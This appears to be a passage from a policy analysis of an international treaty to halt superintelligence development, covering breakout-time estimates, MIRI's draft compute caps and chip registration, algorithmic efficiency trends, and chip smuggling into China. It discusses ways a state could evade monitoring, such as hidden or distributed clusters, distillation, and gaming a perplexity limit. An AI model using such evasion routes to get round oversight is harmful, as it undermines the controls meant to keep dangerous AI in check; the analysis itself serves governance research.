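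Patel was persuaded in large part by AI's record in mathematics, where it has solved famous problems but shown little ability to pose deep questions of its own. Patel argues that this weakness matters even less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better. They can test that by experiment, and an AI that tries thousands of ideas could make a lot of progress without any new theory.

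In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel hosted (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance that within three years better AI would start a long period of accelerating progress on a fixed supply of chips. He thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher figure, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%.

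A cheater under a working chip limit would have a roughly fixed pool of chips, so this argument is also about breakout time. Erdil's view is closer to the small model's figure of 67 months, and Kokotajlo's is closer to its figure of 22 months.

The disagreement is largely about how much the need for experiments limits progress. AI can supply more researchers, but they may have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this objection, because labour grew much faster than compute and progress still sped up. Compute could still become the constraint later. Davidson adds that some methods may show their value only in very large training runs, so a project with few chips could not discover them. This is the best reason to think that a chip limit would preserve a long breakout time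 even if AI did all the research.

Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance within three years is still high for something the treaty is meant to prevent, and a government that accepted his estimate would want a low limit. Chip controls should reduce that chance, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Could a treaty use the estimate?

Forecasters keep revising their estimates of AI progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, he and the other forecasters at the AI Futures Project all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected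 AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. By the same experts' estimates, a limit that kept parties two years from dangerous AI in the spring might have left them much less time by the end of the year.

Measuring today's models better would help only a little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed between analyses. At one doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves a forecast by only about four months. The larger problem is uncertainty about which time horizon would be dangerous. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. If the required horizon is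 uncertain by a factor of 100, the forecast is uncertain by two years, which is as long as the minimum breakout time.

Describing progress as "80% of the way" to danger has a related problem. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale shows how much better. The percentages in the small model avoid this problem by counting the research still to do, but nobody can observe how much remains until it is done.

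Secrecy makes this even harder. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. A treaty body would need that evidence from every leading developer, including those in a rival country. Public models would not be enough, because Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Staff surveys are not much better, judging by METR's (2026) review in May of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was so small.

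The author gives a date for self-improvement but none for the other half of the definition, help with biological attacks, which could come first. An August 2026 policy report from the US think tank IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes and outperform human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. If a cheater could reach dangerous biological capability by adapting a permitted model, without a large training run, limits on chips would add little to breakout time.

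Nobody can yet estimate this breakout time to within a year, so a clause requiring every party to stay two years from dangerous AI would be close to unenforceable. Negotiators could still use the target to choose limits that inspectors can check, such as the number of chips each party may hold and a list of permitted models. The Iran negotiators did this with centrifuges and uranium. Checking that a party has destroyed a model's weights would be harder, since a copy fits on ordinary storage drives.

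Countries would also disagree about lowering the limit later. A country that stands to lose its best model has a strong incentive to insist that the danger is still far off. A country that is behind might even gain from a leak, since under the proposal's rule its rival would have to destroy Model 8 while the country that is behind kept Model 7. Automatic reductions would leave less room for argument. The chip limit could fall on a fixed schedule unless the parties agreed to keep it, much as UN sanctions on Iran were to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A leak would then trigger no change by itself, and a country that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the others that the breakout time was still long enough.

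## The MIRI draft treaty: very low limits on training

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that relies mainly on limits inspectors could check. MIRI has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work on superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

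The draft sets limits meant to keep new models harmless, rather than starting from a breakout time as the LessWrong proposal does. Readers have to work out from its terms how much warning it would give.

### The terms

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep a register of AI chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

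The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first check the code. (In an earlier version, *Article IV* treated a run as approved if a central agency didn't respond within 30 days.) Smaller runs need no permission. Existing models stay legal, but nobody may give them more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of a finished model).

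This is a very low cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. The low cap lengthens breakout by leaving a large gap between the largest lawful run and one that might produce something dangerous. A cheater would also exceed the cap with most of the computing still to do, which gives the others more time to notice.

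Most of the draft concerns chips, which are easier to count than software. Within 120 days, each country must find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). It must also move these clusters into monitored sites, though large data centres can stay where they are, under their present owners. Registration reduces the stock of hidden chips, so a covert breakout takes longer. Consolidation puts the registered chips in a few known places, where other countries can watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

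Inspectors, cameras and power meters would help show whether the chips at monitored sites were running existing models or training new ones. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so slower cables could prevent training. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. The Council may also limit yearly production, so that a country can't build up a large stock and then leave the treaty.

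The draft's last set of limits restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips, because any of these would make breakout faster or easier to hide. Some limits of this kind are probably necessary for any pause longer than a few months, as Barnett, who helped write the draft, argues in a later paper, *The Closing Window* (2026). Inspectors would look for illegal research by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in former AI companies. They would also compare the code of every run above 10^22 FLOP with a list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

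Chip limits would do little to stop this research. An early study found that about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A small team could therefore develop a new method on unregistered chips, but would have trouble testing it at scale.

### Why 16 chips

The limit on unregistered clusters follows from the cap on training. At half utilisation, 16 H100s do 8 × 10^15 useful operations a second, so they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them about 1,981 years.

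Scher and colleagues give two years for a run at the cap, assuming that the chips use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles their speed. That assumption is safer, since a cheater would use the faster format. It also shortens the larger run to about 1,000 years.

The authors use similar arithmetic to decide which clusters countries should look for first. The table below gives their times and deadlines, plus a last column that extends the same assumptions to the larger run.

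| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering it | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 16 years |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 160 years |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | 1,000 years |

The deadlines leave almost no time to respond before a cluster reaches the cap. If the authorities found a cluster of 1,000 chips on day 10, it could be less than two days from the cap. This short notice does little harm if a 10^24 FLOP model is as safe as the authors think, because the cluster would need 16 years to match the largest runs of 2025. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, because it gives the smallest clusters two years, while the treaty allows 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips.

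Post-training is a bigger gap because it can improve an existing model that is far stronger than anything the training cap would allow. Sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit in about 73 days.

### Is the limit too strict?

If an unregistered cluster needs a thousand years or more to match models that have caused no catastrophe, the limit looks stricter than necessary. One reader of the draft suggested a limit of about 64 chips. The reader calculated that an unregistered cluster would still need 50 years to match the largest models of 2025, even if training became ten times as efficient.

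MIRI argues that nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous AI would need, so the cap shouldn't be based on the largest existing runs. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. Limiting what models can do would be better, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late. MIRI also expected any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time training with 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. It admits that the cap is still a gamble.

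If one accepts the cap, the draft treaty's strict limit on cluster size is justified, because 64 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of two years. A tenfold allowance for better methods would last only about two years if efficiency kept tripling annually, so a looser limit depends even more on the research ban.

The cap itself is harder to defend. Uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 10^24 FLOP and not 10^25. A low cap also makes cheating harder to detect. A cluster of 1,600 chips would take two years to reach a cap of 10^26, but 16 chips could reach a cap of 10^24 in the same time, so countries would have to look for much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to get quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors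 probably couldn't monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

### Could a large project stay secret?

The authors are much more confident that a determined intelligence service would notice a large project. Such a project would need thousands of chips, and investigators could look for them by comparing sales records with the register, checking for unusual power use and questioning the technicians who build data centres.

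Some chips would escape anyway. A member of the MIRI team has guessed between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, with the number falling over time as chips wore out. On the assumptions in the table, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months on 10,000 chips and 12 days on 500,000.

Suppose a run of this size were enough to produce the forbidden capability. If detection took 120 days on average and the response took 60, as in the earlier example, the other parties would have about a 99% chance of stopping the 10,000-chip project in time. If detection took two years on average, which is closer to the experience at Natanz, the chance would be about 51%. They couldn't stop the 500,000-chip project at all, because the response alone would take longer than the run. The confidence expressed in the paper is therefore justified only if the hidden stock is near the bottom of the range.

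A secret project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence services might notice. Scher and colleagues admit that a small team using ordinary hardware to work on a different kind of AI would be harder to find.

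Any of these people might also inform on the project. The draft would protect informers from retaliation, give them confidential ways to report and offer asylum to them and their families. It assumes that some staff would be afraid of superintelligence, which is plausible in a world where countries had just signed such a treaty.

The chance that someone informs on a secret project depends heavily on the number of staff. If, for illustration, each person independently has a 0.2% chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 86% in a project of 1,000 people and 18% in a project of 100. The real chances could be lower, because a government would also choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. A project that leaves much of its research to AI agents needs fewer people, so an informant is less likely. Barnett accepts that restrictions aimed at human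 researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate the work.

An informer's report still has to become evidence that other governments accept. A country that receives a formal complaint has five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at short notice, the country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. The Iran deal allowed 24 days.

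But the Council can order an inspection only by consensus, and nothing in the text takes away a member's vote when the suspected site is its own. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Iran had no such veto under the 2015 deal. Each power would still have its own intelligence services and could treat a refusal as a bad sign, but the quick inspection might never happen in the cases that matter most.

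### The 2026 memory limit

The first version of the draft banned spreading one training run over many small clusters, each below the limit of 16 chips. But a cheater could still do this, and if inspectors found one of the clusters, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

A colleague of the authors studied the problem with a computer simulation. In April, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft treaty would now also require countries to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Each unregistered site could then hold fewer chips, and MIRI estimates that a cheater would need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money.

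Both figures are uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. The extra cost probably wouldn't stop a government, and if efficiency tripled every year, better methods would offset it in under eight months. The extra sites matter more because MIRI expects such a project to need tens of thousands of them, all requiring visits from technicians, any of whom might reveal the project. The change also makes some violations easier to prove, because an unregistered cluster above the memory limit breaks the rules whatever it is used for.

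If this weren't enough, countries could lower the limit on unregistered clusters again. Barnett notes that a lower limit would make the search for chips harder and more intrusive.

### What it would cost, and how much warning it would give

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. AI companies and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. The rules would also apply well beyond the big companies, since, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab.

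Some people who favour slower, controlled AI development object that the research ban would also hold back safety work, because researchers learn a lot from studying more capable models. But the draft lets the technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. The authors think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks.

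They don't commit to a breakout time under these training limits. The only figure they give is for a stricter plan they decided against, in which countries would scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They think countries can track chips well enough without this, and that the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing every use of the chips.

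That choice leaves little protection against an overt breakout. The draft doesn't limit how many chips a country may own, although the Council could limit production. A country with two million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about three days. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and first hand over or disable its large clusters, but one that is breaking out might refuse. The other parties would then have to rely on sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The authors mention switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

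Breakout would also start from existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running these models did not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence by much. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research has since made that harder to maintain. If countries signed the draft now, the models behind that speed-up would stay legal. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, as Barnett points out, so people could use it for research on clusters too small to require registration. Inspectors would have to monitor those clusters too, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

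## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

In 2012 AlexNet was the best program for recognising objects in photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt newer open-source designs and found that by 2019 developers could train an equally accurate program with 44 times less computation. The compute needed fell about 1.7-fold a year, on top of any improvement in chips. If a treaty in 2012 had capped training runs at the compute AlexNet used, programs trained within the cap would still have improved for seven years.

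A cap on language models, such as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, would loosen in the same way, at a rate that depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published estimates for language models run from about 1.5-fold to threefold a year, and there are rumours of tenfold gains inside AI companies.

### Fitting a curve to published models

For language models, researchers usually fix a level of loss and ask how much compute it takes to reach it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale.) Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a formula of this form:

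$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* the amount of training text, *Y* the year and *Y*₀ a base year. *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly loss falls as the model and the training text grow, and *a* and *b* set how quickly it falls with time alone. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (*a*/*α* + *b*/*β*) years.

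The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given capability is about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

The method attributes to algorithms any improvement over time that model size and data don't explain. Training runs also grew almost every year, so the effects of better algorithms and larger runs are hard to separate. One proposed correction would cut the estimated 22,000-fold total gain by about a factor of ten, lowering the yearly rate to roughly twofold.

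### Training old and new recipes side by side

A more direct method is to train one model the old way and another the new way, then compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small models. They compared an LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, with a modern transformer, the design nearly all language models use today. At an easy loss target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raises the total reduction to about 76-fold. Spread over 2012 to 2023, that is only 1.5-fold a year.

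But at a harder target, the transformer needed 29 times less compute. Its advantage grows with the size of the run, so an estimate from small runs misses most of it. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching to early transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute better between a larger model and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and this also matters more in large runs. With the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

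The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond these experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope would change the figure a great deal.

The yearly rate also depends on which method is used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models, the measured efficiency of those models would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. For a treaty, the right baseline is the best method available at signing, because a lawful developer would use that anyway. Rates measured from LSTMs may therefore overstate how fast a compute cap loosens.

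More recent methods still show a clear gain at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data. On the other hand, much research on model design went into making very large runs possible, and a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit.

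AI companies probably measure their own progress differently. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold.

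The second number is the right one for a treaty with a fixed cap, since lawful runs can't grow. Davidson considers the correction small for an intelligence explosion, which might take a year or less. Over ten years, though, the difference between 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold compounds to a factor of about 18.

### OpenAI's faster fall in 2026

In November OpenAI released data that seem to show a much faster rate. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's figures for loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156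 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Algorithmic efficiency isn't necessarily growing seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and a plot of loss against date can't separate the two effects. A rough calculation suggests that the old pace was abnormally slow. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Combined with efficiency gains of two- to threefold a year, this means effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. If a tenfold increase lowers loss by only 0.022, lowering it by 0.156 in one year would take seven tenfold increases, or a factor of ten million. In practice it would take even more, because each tenfold increase usually lowers loss by less than the one before.

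The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power almost at once. This is partly guesswork from public remarks, but it fits the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

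The measurement could also be wrong. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI's newer models divide text into different units, which may affect the comparison, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Two broader indices of AI capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

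So the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to how fast a treaty's cap would loosen. But gw's explanation raises another problem for a treaty, because it implies that researchers can accumulate improvements for two years while large runs stall, and then get most of the benefit within months.

### A cap kept for ten years

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and never changes the cap. The second column below gives the compute that would be needed, using the methods available at signing, to match a run at the cap ten years later. The third gives the time until a run at the cap matches the largest runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

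In the earlier example, a cheating state with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 289 days to break out. The last column shows the most chips the treaty could leave that state after five years if breakout is still to take 289 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A 10^24 FLOP run matches, after ten years | Years to match the largest 2025 runs | Chips allowed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 13,000 |
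| 1.9-fold | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 | 4,000 |
| 2.1-fold | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 8 | 2,400 |
| 3-fold | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 6 | 400 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the same legal limit eventually permits models as capable as one trained with more than 100 times the compute of the largest 2025 run. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, models within the limit are still well short of the largest 2025 runs after ten years. Doubling the yearly rate therefore changes the result about a thousandfold over ten years, and the published estimates don't rule out either rate.

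To keep lawful models as weak as they were at signing, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises. It would have to halve about every 20 months if efficiency rose 1.5-fold a year, and about every seven and a half months if efficiency rose threefold a year. After ten years at the faster rate, the cap would be 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. No inspector could enforce that cap, because a single H100 could perform that much computation in about 12 hours.

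Lowering the cap on training also does not slow a cheater who already has the chips. To hold breakout time constant, countries would have to keep scrapping chips they had bought for lawful purposes.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A limit of this kind wouldn't need lowering as pretraining methods improved, because a more efficient run would reach it with less compute. But a developer could game it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude, though subtler ones might get through. Auditors would also need access to the model and its training data,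 which a state with a hidden project wouldn't give them, whereas inspectors can count chips without that access.

### Gains after pretraining

A limit on pretraining loss also leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out there that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. This stage can have a large effect on capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

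The o3 model is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, switching from conventional to reasoning models improves capability as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That equals about two years of progress if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or nearly six if it falls 1.5-fold. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. A cap on training doesn't limit that compute, so a state with many chips could get better answers from a model the agreement allows by letting it work longer. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

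Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the cap counts only the new run, it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Open-weight models would provide a permanent supply of models to distill from. Scher and colleagues report that one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times their proposed cap.

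A cheater could also start from an open-weight model and keep training it. Suppose the forbidden capability needs 10^27 FLOP and the open model was trained with 10^26. If the cheater continues pretraining, the head start saves a tenth of the run, or 29 of the 289 days. But if better post-training were worth a tenfold increase in compute, it could close the gap, and breakout would take only as long as the post-training. The best open models are already reasoning models, so the cheater would need a further advance of that size, and it is uncertain whether one is available. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

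### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

There is a good case that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. If most past gains appeared only as training runs grew, stopping that growth would cut off the main source of gains. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, both because developers couldn't use the best methods at full scale and because they might never discover them. A method as important as the transformer could look useless in a small run. If data supplied most of the recent gains, as Patel and Han found, progress could also stall once developers had filtered the internet as well as they could, unless AI-written text proves a good substitute.

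However, 10^24 FLOP is a lot of compute for an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels, which were far below the cap. The cap would therefore not have prevented that discovery. It would still have slowed progress by stopping the advantage from growing further, but by less than preventing the discovery would have.

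Much useful research needs even less compute. The gains Patel and Han measured were visible in runs of 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the most MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, could complete a run of that size in about 21 minutes at half utilisation, which allows about 25,000 runs a year. Few research teams could think of that many good experiments, but AI might. Patel and Han quote Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find just by testing them. Some of those findings would fail in larger models, and a cheater confined to 16 chips couldn't tell which. METR's report on Anthropic identified no foreseeable bottlenecks, which Davidson treats as evidence against a strong dependence on ever larger runs.

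Companies would still have reasons to look for better methods. Larsen and colleagues argue that limiting training without limiting research builds up a stock of unused methods, which others could steal or leak and which a company could apply all at once if it broke the rules. Three years of progress at 1.9-fold a year would cut the 289-day breakout time to 42 days. A ban on research would slow the build-up. Larsen and colleagues favour the loss limit even without a research ban, because a delay is useful if the later catch-up doesn't cancel it.

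A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap with no ban on research, a reasonable planning assumption is that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability halves about once a year, which is close to what recent comparisons of old and new training recipes found. People did most of the research in the years those comparisons cover, so the true rate could be higher if AI systems do more of it. Gains after pretraining would add to the rate.

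The treaty's technical body could check the figure every year by training a model at the compute cap with the best public recipe, then calculating how much compute the previous year's recipe would need to match it. MIRI estimates that a run of that size would cost around a million dollars, so this would be cheap. The check would miss any method that a company or government had kept secret.

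## Smuggled chips in China: how long hidden compute stays hidden

As training methods improve, a cheater needs fewer chips, so smaller hidden stocks become dangerous. The best real-world evidence on how well such stocks stay hidden comes from smuggling. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have since moved chips into the country through shell companies and cloud providers in other countries. Like a covert project violating an AI treaty, they have to buy and move large numbers of chips while a government tries to trace them.

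### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and two cases make up almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. No one has proven that the other 50,000 or so went to China, so the model allows for anything from none to all of them.

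Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. In the first, it discounts the alleged cases for false or exaggerated claims, which leaves roughly half, and then divides by the share of smuggling that is detected. It assumes this share is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If the credible cases come to 140,000, the total is 560,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.4 million at 10% and 175,000 at 80%. The study's median estimate by this method is 530,000.

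The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and the assumed value comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second route multiplies the number of sellers inside China by what each sells in a year. For 2024, the study assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips each, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000 chips. This route doesn't assume a detection rate, but its result implies that about a fifth of the smuggling has been detected. The two routes agree fairly well, but the second route's range of 230,000 to 2.3 million is too wide to rule out much.

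An earlier report from the US think tank CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is similar, at 169,000, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS model. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the data were patchy.

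### From shipment to exposure

The dates of the largest cases put an upper limit on how long each stayed out of public view.

| Case | When the chips moved | When it became public | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers worth $510 million | April–May 2025 | By late April 2026 | About 13 months |
| Megaspeed's imports | 2023 to November 2025 | Late 2025 | Nearly 3 years |
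| Black-market sales of over $1 billion | April–July 2025 | July 2025 | Under 4 months |

For Megaspeed, the true delay could be weeks or years, or anything in between, depending on which shipments went missing. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI reports that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment. The US government's detection time was therefore shorter than listed in the table, although its allies might not have acted until they saw the evidence.

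These delays are a poor guide to the typical case, because the table leaves out chips that nobody has found. Most of the estimated chips arrived in 2025, so by April 2026 they had been in China for about a year on average. If 25% had been discovered by then, and the chance of discovery was the same every month, a rough estimate of the average time to discovery would be three and a half years. It would be nine and a half years if only 10% had been discovered, and seven and a half months if 80% had. The three-and-a-half-year estimate is a little longer than the 31 months in Gan's model of a pause.

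Luck also matters, because a few large cases make up much of the public total. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, that total would be only about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

A covert state project might be harder or easier to find than these chips. It might be harder because reselling banned chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and talk to reporters, which a secret project would not do. It might be easier because a treaty body with a larger budget and a right to inspect should do better than the Commerce Department, which has had little money for the search. CNAS calculates that the profits from three smuggling cases were more than double the department's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

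Even exposed smuggling cases mostly reveal who sold and shipped the chips. They don't show where the chips are now or what they are being used for, and an inspector would need to know both.

### What 660,000 chips could do

In the earlier example, the forbidden capability needs 10^27 FLOP and chips run at 40% utilisation. If the chips are all in one place, the basic formula gives a breakout time of 44 days for the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, 100 days for the low estimate of 290,000, and 18 days for the high estimate of 1.6 million. If the other parties need 60 days to respond, they would be too late at the median estimate even if they detected the run on its first day. At the low estimate, they would have 40 days to detect it, and with an average detection time of 120 days, their chance of doing so is about 28%.

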